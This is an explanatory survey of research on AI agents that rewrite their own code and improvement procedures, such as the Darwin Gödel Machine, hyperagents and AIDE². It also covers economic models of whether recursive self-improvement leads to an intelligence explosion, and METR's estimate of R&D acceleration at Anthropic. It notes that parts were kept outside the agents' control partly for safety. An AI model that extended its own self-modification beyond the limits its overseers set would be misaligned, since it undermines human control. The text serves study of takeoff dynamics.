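A system that stores procedures has to choose how much detail to keep. Exact commands save the most work when the new task is nearly the same as the old one, though they also do the most damage when the two only look alike. General advice is safer and applies to more tasks, but it leaves more for the agent to work out. STRATA reduces the risk by supplying no memory when nothing it has stored is similar enough to the new task. This rule also excludes any useful memory that doesn't resemble the task.

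## Agents that rewrite their own improvement procedure

STRATA's agent collects its own notes, but its designers decided what kinds of notes it keeps, how it searches them and when it deletes them. Most of the systems described so far likewise repeat an improvement procedure that people chose.

A fixed procedure can find only the kinds of improvement it was designed to find. Suppose an agent gives good answers in a form that the scoring software can't read. A procedure that rewrites only the agent's advice about reasoning will never fix this. Developers could add a second procedure to improve the first, but the second would itself be fixed, and so would a third added to improve the second. One solution is to let the meta agent, the part of the system that proposes changes, change itself as well.

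The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described such a system in theory and called it a Gödel machine. It rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for most changes to a practical AI system, so recent systems test their changes instead.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a programming agent that edits its own code. Each round has four steps:

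1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. A language model reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes a general improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks, and joins the archive if it works and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of faults in real software, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying model did not change, so all of the improvement came from changes to the code around it, such as better editing tools.

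The design assumes that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at improving itself. This is reasonable because editing one's own code is a programming task. It would not be reasonable for poetry, since an agent could write much better poems without getting better at editing code. The second step is also fixed, because people wrote the instructions for diagnosing failures specifically for programming.

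Even within programming, the evidence for the assumption is weaker than the scores suggest. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) reanalysed the system's public logs. In the edits studied, the system had chosen at random which of the parent's failures to diagnose. If the diagnoses were useful, new agents should have fixed the diagnosed failures more often than the parent's other failures. Over 145 edits, they fixed 8.3% of the diagnosed failures and 11.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

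A typical edit on SWE-bench fixed about seven tasks out of 58 and broke about six. Better agents did not make better edits. In a simulated run, edits had no effect on average but varied in quality, and the system kept building on the good ones. The best simulated agent typically reached 51%, almost the same as the real one. Selection alone could therefore have produced the rising scores, even if the agents never got better at making edits.

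The share of attempts that produced a working agent did improve when agents edited themselves, from 43% in the first half of the SWE-bench run to 55% in the second half. When the original agent did all the editing, the share fell from 42% to 23%, apparently because it coped less well with code that had changed so much. This benefit of self-editing is real but limited, since the share can't exceed 100%.

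He could have missed some useful diagnoses, because the instructions asked for general improvements, and an edit that helped equally with every failure would not have favoured the diagnosed one. But the edits raised scores very little on average, so few of them can have been broadly useful.

In a separate experiment, a small model revised its own instructions after seeing the correct answer to a question it had got wrong. It then answered that question correctly 52% of the time, compared with 27% for other questions it had got wrong. But its overall score fell by 19 points, partly because many revisions changed the rules on the length and format of answers. Across He's experiments, gains on new questions came mainly where many failures had one fixable cause, such as a bad rule about rounding. This fits the shared-elements theory, since correcting an error helps with other questions where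 the same error occurs.

A successor, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), tries to improve the diagnosis by comparing agents with each other. It also cites a finding from the Huxley–Gödel Machine, another system of this kind, that an agent's current score does not always match its potential for further self-improvement. If so, choosing parents by score may pass over some of the agents best able to improve themselves.

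### The case for metacognition that a system can revise

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position: Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, argue that fixed loops can't sustain self-improvement. They divide metacognition, the work of directing one's own learning, into three parts. Knowledge covers what the agent can do, what a task demands and which ways of learning exist. Planning means choosing what to learn and how. Evaluation means checking whether the plan is working and changing it if not. They call metacognition extrinsic when people fix these decisions in advance, and intrinsic when the agent makes them as it learns.

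"Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning" predicts that extrinsic metacognition, in which an agent improves by a fixed procedure that people designed, will fail in two situations. The first is when the tasks change. Training on answers that a program can check works for arithmetic, but not for tasks whose answers no program can check. The second is when the agent outgrows the procedure. An athlete new to a sport may improve through simple corrections but later needs more subtle ones. Similarly, self-training becomes less effective as an agent's ability to solve problems catches up with its ability to judge the answers.

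Liu and van der Schaar base their case on a comparison of existing systems. STaR, which trains a model on its own successful reasoning, leaves all these decisions to people. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, chooses what to learn next, and it did better than a version with a curriculum written by an expert. But Voyager always learns by writing and storing small programs. Liu and van der Schaar acknowledge that their hypothesis still needs systematic study, and they do not recommend full independence, because an agent left alone could get stuck in an unproductive loop or drift from what people want.

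They also suggest that metacognition could work the same way across subjects. An agent that reviews its learning looks at a record of progress, and such records may have the same form whether the agent is learning mathematics or navigation. If they are right, practice at improving in one subject should help an agent improve in another.

### How a hyperagent works

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested this prediction in *Hyperagents* (March 2026, revised November 2026). A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that edits the program, including itself. The initial hyperagent was deliberately simple. Its task agent made one call to a language model. Its meta agent could run commands, edit files and look up earlier results, but its only instruction was to modify any part of the code.

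The system keeps an archive, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, but has no fixed diagnosis step. Each new hyperagent first attempts a few tasks, and attempts the rest only if it does well enough. To choose parents, the system gives hyperagent *i* a weight:

*w*ᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(αᵢ − *m*))) × 1 / (1 + *n*ᵢ)

Here αᵢ is the hyperagent's score, *m* is the average of the three best scores in the archive, and *n*ᵢ is the number of working offspring the hyperagent already has. Its chance of being selected as a parent is proportional to its weight. If *m* is 0.58, a hyperagent that scores 0.60 and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.11, while one that scores 0.40 and has no offspring gets 0.14. The lower-scoring one is slightly more likely to become a parent, so the system keeps exploring designs that may prove useful later.

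A hyperagent can't change this formula, the tests, the underlying language models or the number of rounds. Zhang and colleagues fixed these partly for safety and partly to keep the runs comparable.

The system ran for 100 rounds on two kinds of task at once. In paper review, the agent read an AI paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In robotics, it wrote a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated robot's movements while the robot learns. The agent practised writing reward functions for walking, but the final test was to write one that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table shows median scores from five runs on the final tests.

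| System | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| First hyperagent, before any changes | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as designed for programming | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, with the first meta agent making every edit | 0.0 | 0.213 |

Hyperagents did much better than the unadapted Darwin Gödel Machine, but not significantly better than the version researchers had adapted by hand. Letting the system revise its own procedure therefore worked about as well as having a person revise it. This supports Liu and van der Schaar's point about changing tasks, since a person would otherwise have to revise the procedure again for each new subject.

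### From reviewing papers to grading mathematics

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the hyperagents had become better at improving agents in general by moving them to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Each solution receives one of four possible grades, and the score is the share of grades that match an expert's.

They measured the result with imp@k, short for improvement at *k*. A meta agent receives a task agent and makes up to *k* new versions of it. Then:

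imp@*k* = (test score of the best new version) − (test score of the starting version)

From each of the five earlier runs, they took the hyperagent whose descendants had improved most and gave it 50 rounds. The meta agent could not change during these rounds, so the test measured how good an improver it already was. They then chose the best version using separate problems. They also tried transferring only one of the hyperagent's two parts.

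| What they transferred | imp@50 in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

This is the clearest evidence so far of broad transfer from AI reflection. What the task agents had learned about papers and robots helped little with grading mathematics, as expected from the human evidence. But the meta agents' skill carried over almost completely, and every run that used them did better than every run without transfer.

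The result is less surprising given what a meta agent practises, which is reading test results and editing a short program so that a language model scores higher. It does this whether the program reviews papers or grades proofs, so the old and new tasks share most of their elements. Reviewing and grading are also fairly similar, since both involve reading a technical text and choosing a label. The meta agent therefore needed only near transfer to produce a gain in a new subject.

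The size of the gain is misleading because the starting score of zero was partly a formatting failure. The first task agent did not put its grades in the format the scoring software required, so it would have scored zero however well it graded. Fixing the format alone could have raised the score substantially. The instructions for one of the later graders included an estimate that about 35% of solutions were fully correct. If that is roughly right, a program that called every solution correct, in the proper format, would have scored about 0.35.

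Still, the original meta agent had 50 rounds to find the problem and hardly ever made progress, while the transferred meta agents succeeded every time and went well above 0.35. They had learned something useful, even if part of it was to check why an agent was failing before trying to make it smarter.

### A head start or a higher ceiling

A transferred system can have a head start over a system that starts from scratch, so that it reaches a good score sooner but the other system eventually catches up. It can also have a higher ceiling and level off at a score the other system never reaches, which would mean that earlier self-improvement had extended what the system could eventually do. The 50-round test can't show which advantage the transferred system has.

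Zhang and colleagues also ran a longer comparison in which the hyperagents could keep rewriting their meta agents. After 200 rounds, the transferred systems reached a median of 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that is not statistically significant. The original system, which had achieved almost nothing in 50 rounds with a fixed meta agent, had learned to do nearly as well without the transfer.

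The transferred systems had already reached 0.630 after 50 rounds with fixed meta agents, so 150 more rounds and the freedom to keep rewriting themselves added only about 0.01. If better improvers were producing still better improvers, we would expect a larger gain by then.

The results therefore support a head start. They don't rule out a slightly higher ceiling, because there were only five runs of each kind and, with 100 test problems, a score near 0.63 is uncertain by about 0.05 either way. Zhang and colleagues point out that gains are harder to make at higher scores, but there was still room to improve. A grader written by people scored 0.670 on the same test, and 200 rounds with a transferred meta agent raised its score to 0.700. The researchers did not try the same grader with the original meta agent, so the transfer may not have contributed to this gain.

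The head start also took extra computation, since each transferred system came from a run of 100 rounds on the earlier tasks. That would be worthwhile for someone who wanted to use the same meta agent on many subjects.

In all of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds. They suggest that the fixed set of tasks and tests may be responsible. The frozen language models are another possible cause, because better code can only make better use of what the models can already do. Zhang and colleagues describe gains that accumulate across runs, but write in their introduction that the results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a later paper, calls hyperagents "fully open-ended", which is hard to reconcile with the plateau and with the fixed tasks, tests and models.

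### What the meta agents had learned

Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer mainly to software the hyperagents had written to record every version's score and calculate whether recent versions were better than earlier ones, and to notes they kept, which later versions consulted. In one note, the system recorded that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but rejected too many papers, and that version 64 was better balanced. When version 66 began accepting 94% of papers and its accuracy fell to 52%, the system recorded that an earlier change had gone too far and planned stricter criteria.

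Good students similarly keep their practice-test scores, write down why they lost marks and change their methods if the scores don't rise. These habits suit any subject that has tests, and they keep students from trusting a study method because it feels easy. Unlike the strategy memories that other agents store, the notes these agents keep are mostly about how to improve the agent, although some also contain advice about the task.

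The hyperagents also learned to give their reviewer a definite method. One version told the reviewer to be rigorous and critical, which did not work reliably. A later version worked better by having the reviewer go through a checklist of weaknesses and then apply set rules for accepting or rejecting a paper. This resembles a finding about critical-thinking courses. In Heijltjes's third experiment, students became less confident about unfamiliar problems without getting better at solving them. For both the agents and the students, a definite method seems more useful than a critical attitude.

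The comparison with students is limited because a hyperagent receives a score after every change, whereas a student may wait weeks for one, and much human work is never scored. The explanation is also based on reading the code, and nobody removed the score tracker or the notes to see how much of the transfer would disappear.

### Whether a fixed improver holds a system back

Hyperagents made little progress when the first meta agent stayed fixed and did all the editing. But that meta agent had only a one-line instruction, so the result shows that a very basic fixed procedure is a handicap. A good fixed procedure may limit progress much less.

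The best evidence on this comes from *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with *Hyperagents*. Its system, AIDE², modifies a research agent, a program that improves other programs by running experiments. In the main run, an agent that people had developed over two years proposed 99 changes to a simpler agent and accepted seven. The simpler agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the human-designed agent's 0.749.

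The gains were fairly broad. The final agent matched or beat the human-designed one on four sets of tasks that were not used to choose the changes. One set was a single weather-forecasting problem, run three times, that was unlike any of the selection tasks. The changes again included general working habits, such as pursuing several approaches at once and reminding the agent of recent errors when they became frequent.

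The agent that proposed the changes stayed the same throughout, although Srikanth and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement. It was a capable agent, and it was still finding useful changes at step 85.

Srikanth and colleagues then tested whether an improved agent was also a better improver. They took the best agent from the first 50 steps and let it propose the changes in three new runs, while the human-designed agent did so in three others. All six runs started with the same agent to improve. The average final score was 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the human-designed one. The improved agent's runs got close to their final scores after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the human-designed agent's, which may be another head start. The researchers regard the comparison as inconclusive because each agent had only three runs, and they say that more would be too expensive.

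Making more of the procedure editable does not guarantee a better one. In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. Their rules averaged 0.491 across paper review and robotics, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the researchers' rule, although none of the differences was significant. In every run, the hyperagents produced versions of a well-known method that gives a bonus to options tried less often. This resembles amplification, since the method was probably in the language model's training data.

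### A threshold of self-knowledge

These systems can read and edit their own code, but not the weights of the model they run on. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) argues that this limit may explain why self-improvement keeps levelling off.

The design of these agents starts from a question the mathematician John von Neumann asked about how a machine could build another at least as complex as itself. He thought that machines below a certain level of complexity could only build simpler ones, while those above it could build equally or more complex ones. A machine that reproduces itself needs a part that does the building and a description of the whole machine. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in logic, guarantees that a program can obtain and use a complete description of itself.

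By analogy, they propose that self-improvement has a threshold. A system above it could form a sufficiently complete description of what it is improving, simulate the effects of changes, and choose changes based on the results. A system below it would improve only partially, depend on outside help, or even get worse. They conclude that current language models have only "quasi-introspection", because the models can report some things about themselves but lack full access to their own workings. They present the threshold as a hypothesis and say that the theorem alone does not show that current models fall below it.

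The hypothesis gives a reason to doubt that better notes and checklists will be enough, and it fits Zeng's finding that models often fail to predict their own behaviour. But the evidence from self-editing agents is mixed. A hyperagent has a complete description of its own code, yet its improvement still levelled off. The hypothesis could still hold if the language model is the part that needs improving, but the result does mean that full access to the surrounding program is not enough to sustain improvement.

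Self-knowledge may also be less necessary than the analogy suggests. Natural selection produced human brains without understanding them, and He's simulations show that untargeted edits plus selection could account for the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains. Greater self-knowledge might make the search much more efficient, but Zhang, Yuan and Zhang themselves prove that no general method can decide whether a change to a program is an improvement. Even a system above the threshold would therefore have to test its changes or make only the few it could prove were improvements.

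## When improvements compound and when they level off

Many of the gains described so far shrank from one round to the next. Whether gains across AI as a whole will also shrink depends on how much each improvement helps produce the next one. Economists have simple formulas for this, which also help identify where a lack of far transfer would matter.

### A constant ratio between gains

Suppose each gain is ρ times as large as the one before. If the first gain is *G* and ρ is less than 1, the gains approach a fixed total:

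total = *G* + ρ*G* + ρ²*G* + … = *G* / (1 − ρ)

With a first gain of 10 points, the totals are:

| ρ | After 2 rounds | After 10 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 65 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 100 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 21 | 159 | No limit |

After two rounds, a process that will level off at 100 points is only two points behind one that will keep speeding up. A short experiment can't distinguish them unless the gains shrink sharply, as they did in Strozzi's self-training runs, where ρ was about 0.26 on the easy tasks and 0.55 on the hard ones.

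A ratio of test scores can also mislead. Scores can't exceed 100%, so ρ must eventually fall below 1 however good the system becomes. The ratio also ignores time, so it misses the compounding when equal gains take a year, then a month, then a day. Economists avoid both problems by measuring how much useful work AI software can do on a fixed set of computers, and how long that amount takes to double.

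### The research-growth model

The usual model comes from work by the economist Charles Jones in 1995 on innovation in general. Applied to AI software, it is:

growth rate of *A* = *c* · *L*^λ · *A*^(−β)

- *A* is the level of the software. If *A* doubles, the same computers can do twice as much useful work.
- *L* is research effort, which we can think of as the number of researchers, human or AI.
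- λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make it only 41% faster, because they duplicate some of each other's work.
- β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and effort stays the same, the growth rate halves each time the software doubles.
- *c* is a constant that sets the overall pace.

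Lambert's worry about parallel agents in *Lossy self-improvement* concerns λ. He expects thousands of copies of similar models to propose much the same solutions, wasting most of the extra effort.

As long as people do the research, better software doesn't create more researchers, and growth slows unless companies keep hiring. If AI does the research, better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, so *L* rises in step with *A*. Putting *A* in place of *L* gives:

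growth rate of *A* = *c* · *A*^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β. If they are equal, the software keeps doubling at a steady pace. If λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the last. Economists usually report the ratio λ/β, which is the number of times the software doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, after which the same computers can run two such researchers. What happens next depends on how many papers each further doubling needs:

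| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, if they triple | Months | Papers needed, if they rise by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

If the number of papers triples with each doubling, λ/β is 0.63 and progress slows. If it rises by half, the ratio is 1.71 and each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. By the sum from the start of this section, the doubling times, starting at two months, then add up to 2/(1 − 0.75), or 8 months. Taken literally, this means the software would double infinitely many times within eight months, so the ratio must fall at some point as the software approaches physical limits.

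A ratio below 1 can still allow very fast progress for a while. Forethought considers a case in which the first doubling takes a month and the ratio is 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software becomes about 30 times as good in under a year. In this model the software never stops improving, though its growth rate keeps falling. This weakens Yudkowsky's claim that a gradual takeoff needs an improbably exact rate of diminishing returns, because a range of ratios below 1 would produce one.

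### Estimates of the ratio

If the software has been improving at a steady rate, the rising effort must have just offset the rising difficulty. We can then estimate the ratio from two growth rates:

λ/β = (growth rate of *A*) / (growth rate of *L*)

For example, Forethought divides a 28% annual improvement in algorithms in general by annual growth of about 7% in computing jobs and degrees, which gives 4, a figure it treats with great caution. Its other estimates range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logical formulas, with 1.4 for image recognition.

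Forethought's best guess is that the ratio for AI software is between 1 and 4. This range allows for better use of models after training and for entirely new abilities, which the measurements miss and which might each double the ratio. Forethought then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which AI companies get no new computers. These adjustments are judgements, and each is large enough to decide whether the ratio is above or below 1.

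In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Tadepalli compares his estimate with earlier ones by Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and others, and Ho and Whitfill (*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, 2025).

| Estimate | Based on | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
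| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and others | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Every range except Ho and Whitfill's for language models includes values both above and below 1. Ho and Whitfill think the whole debate rests on weak data and badly specified models, and that experiments would settle more than further estimates from past trends.

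One reason for doubt is that past improvements came while companies were also buying far more computing power. Gundlach and others retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold came from changes whose benefit doesn't depend on the scale of training. That is growth of about 9% a year. Dividing it by Tadepalli's figure for the growth in research staff would give a ratio of only about 0.1.

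That figure is probably too pessimistic. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that researchers may have found methods suited to large scales because their computing power kept growing. With fixed computing power, they would have had more reason to look for other kinds of improvement, but nobody knows how many they would have found.

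Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the strength of the whole loop, from better software to more capable models to faster research, measuring capability with an index from the research group Epoch AI. Tripling the software's efficiency raises the index by about seven points, and they estimate that tripling it again takes about three times as much research effort as the first time. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if those seven points roughly triple research productivity, or about 15% per point.

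Cunningham and colleagues put the actual productivity gain at around 9% per point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between early 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, while its staff reported that AI had made them up to four times as productive. The researchers think the staff's estimate is very likely too high, which would make the true gain per point lower still. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they expect each point to raise productivity more as models improve. In a note for METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, two of them wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

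### Work that does not speed up

The model treats research as one kind of work that AI either does or doesn't do. In practice, AI may speed up some tasks and leave others alone. If a share *s* of the work becomes *n* times as fast, the whole becomes faster by:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*n*)

Suppose a project takes ten hours, and AI makes eight of them ten times as fast. Those eight hours shrink to 0.8 and the other two stay the same, so the project takes 2.8 hours, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take two hours, so the speed-up could not exceed five times.

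This rule, known as Amdahl's law, comes from computer design and assumes that every project needs the same mix of tasks. But a company may be able to change the mix. For example, it could have AI test 20 ideas instead of asking its best researcher which is most promising. Tadepalli's main calculation assumes a moderate amount of such substitution. In this calculation, with 80% of tasks automated and unlimited AI labour, research effort could rise to at most about 62 times its original level, compared with 5 times under Amdahl's law.

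The same arithmetic applies to the software that the research improves. Cunningham and colleagues consider a model whose training involves two processes, only one of which AI is good at improving. If each uses half the compute, making one ten times as efficient cuts the total by 45%, and improving it further can never cut the total by more than half. They expect this to produce "growth spurts," in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI also learns to improve the other process.

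### Whether experiments are a bottleneck

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments use computing power. If a company needs one large experiment to test each idea, most of the ideas from a million AI researchers will have to wait for computing power.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far thinking can replace experiments. They collected data on staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per employee. They used this change to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a company replaces one input with another when their relative prices change.

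If the elasticity is above 1, thinking can replace computing well enough that the condition for acceleration is still λ > β. If it is below 1, the supply of computing caps research effort, and acceleration would require ideas to get easier to find as the software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. An elasticity of exactly 1 is an intermediate case. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes this value for technology in general and gives thinking a weight of 0.7, based on labour's share of research spending. Acceleration would then require λ/β to exceed about 1.4.

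Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of the calculation. When they counted all research computing equally, the elasticity was 2.58. In the other version, they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models had grown so much that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, and the elasticity was about zero.

Neither answer is reliable. The economists had only 27 observations and had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

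Forethought thinks AI researchers could find ways around a shortage of computing power. They could remove bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, or work on prompts and scaffolds, which take little computing power to test. Better software also reduces the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size. But Whitfill and Wu note that this doesn't allow more experiments at the frontier, because the same improvements also make frontier models more powerful.

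The best way around the bottleneck may be to predict large results from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Gundlach's findings suggest that this approach has a limit, because small experiments could easily miss innovations that help only at large scale.

Training a new model can also take months, which would slow self-improvement even if ideas were plentiful. Forethought expects this to delay an acceleration rather than prevent it, because developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run.

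### Where far transfer comes in

Far transfer mainly affects *s*, the share of research tasks that an improved skill helps with. It has little to do with how hard the remaining ideas are, how much researchers duplicate each other's work or how many experiments a company can afford. The table shows what happens when an AI system gets better at some part of AI research.

| Share of the work that speeds up | Speed-up if that part becomes 10 times as fast | Speed-up if that part takes no time |
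|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

If an improved skill applies to only 30% of the work, perfecting it makes research less than one and a half times as fast. If practice affects AI systems as narrowly as memory drills affect people, and if AI research consists of many unrelated tasks, then the argument from human training holds, because each gain would help with too little of the next round of research for improvements to compound.

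But the argument depends on both conditions, and the second may be false because AI research is itself one domain. A system that gets better at writing training code, running experiments and interpreting the results may need only near transfer to get better at the next round. So even if AI systems share people's failure to show far transfer, the self-improvement loop can still run, and a slow takeoff doesn't follow from local gains.

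Cunningham and colleagues formalize this point by dividing AI capability into a narrow kind, which helps with AI research, and a broad kind, which helps with the rest of the economy. Only the narrow kind appears in the condition for AI software to keep accelerating, so software could improve faster and faster while models got no better at nursing or negotiation.

Far transfer would then affect how the gains spread to other work, though they could also spread without it, because AI research produces better ways of making models. If a system discovers a training method that needs half as many examples, developers can use it to train a model in law, even if the system that found it knows no law. Students who take a critical-thinking course have no comparable way to pass on what they learn.

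A better training method still needs problems to train on. Developers can generate programming problems and check the answers automatically, but good legal judgement is harder to score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think an acceleration in easily checked work, such as software and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than an acceleration in all kinds of work.

### How varied AI research is

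The near-transfer reply works only if the tasks that make up AI research have a lot in common. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is a first attempt to list them, modelled on a US government database of the tasks in about 1,000 jobs. It groups more than 60 tasks into six categories that follow the research cycle and rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human help). Just the work of running models includes watching for problems during training, keeping large clusters of computers healthy and maintaining the service that customers use.

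Many of these tasks involve code, and many follow the same pattern of making a change, measuring the result and deciding what to do next. The hyperagents' habit of tracking scores helped with paper review, robotics and grading mathematics, so it should help in much of AI research too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a leading model into engineering and research. Good working habits probably transfer most easily within engineering.

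Other tasks need different skills. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small model with coordinating five projects in a million lines of code when nobody has defined success. Someone also has to decide which experiments to run, and whether a method that worked on a small model is worth an expensive test on a large one. In the LISP experiments, even writing code and evaluating it were separate skills.

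Lambert gives examples of how far a narrow skill can fall short. Agents can already lower a model's error on a standard test, but people don't always find a better-scoring model more useful. He says over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. When he was a doctoral student, many people expected automated searches for better model designs to transform the field, but the searches did not change his job.

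Tadepalli's calculation gives a more favourable answer, though it assumes away much of the problem. He lets the share of automated tasks grow as AI improves, and finds that acceleration then requires two things. AI has to take over new tasks quickly enough, or human work holds everything back. It also has to get more efficient at the tasks it already does, or a fixed supply of computing gets spread over more and more tasks. Each requirement has a ratio like λ/β that must exceed 1. His central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, so he thinks efficiency is the likelier obstacle. Both ratios exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations, but he does not regard that figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion.

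If Tadepalli is right, the breadth of AI skills is already growing fast enough. But he infers this from METR's measurements of the longest software and research tasks that models can complete half the time. He assumes that a model can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it, so each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the remaining human work, whatever the work is. A model that can do eight hours of programming but can't do the ten-minute task of choosing a good research question would contradict this assumption. If AI research contains many short tasks that models can't do, the automated share will grow more slowly than he estimates. A reader of Ho and Whitfill's article made a related objection, that researchers should study what stops AI from doing the necessary tasks, including its difficulty in generalising.

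Even then, a lack of far transfer might not keep the share low for long. Developers can train one model on thousands of kinds of task, so near transfer alone could cover most of Epoch AI's sixty or so tasks, except those whose results can't be judged quickly. This argument is therefore strongest for engineering and for research whose results can be measured. The bottleneck formula can be used to estimate how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

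### Reflection beside other sources of progress

A system that levels off when it reflects on its own work can still improve in other ways. GPT-3 was essentially a larger version of GPT-2, trained with much more computing power, and it could write working programs and translate between languages. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that the computing used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result each year to about a third of the previous year's amount. Tadepalli uses an estimate that 46% of the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete comes from algorithms and the rest from computing.

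Reflection accounts for only part of the algorithmic share. People still contribute many of the ideas, and some apparent progress in algorithms is really progress in data, such as better filtering of training text. Most of these sources of progress would continue if self-criticism and self-training stopped producing gains. They could also run out while reflection was still working, for example if companies could no longer afford more computers.

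Income can also create a feedback loop. More capable models earn more money, which pays for the computing and data that make the next models more capable. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with one in which progress in each field of research helps the others. In the paper's simple simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years if AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. This result suggests that gains may not have to spread far beyond AI research to matter a great deal. But the economic loop does require models to be useful outside AI research, since a model good only at improving AI would have few other customers to pay for its successor's computers.

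## What this changes in takeoff forecasts

Most estimates of whether AI progress will compound come from past trends. In November 2026, METR and OpenAI published measurements from inside two companies that build leading models. METR's results led some forecasters to move their dates forward by a year or more.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

A small team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment for the work.

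The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI capability index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

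Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

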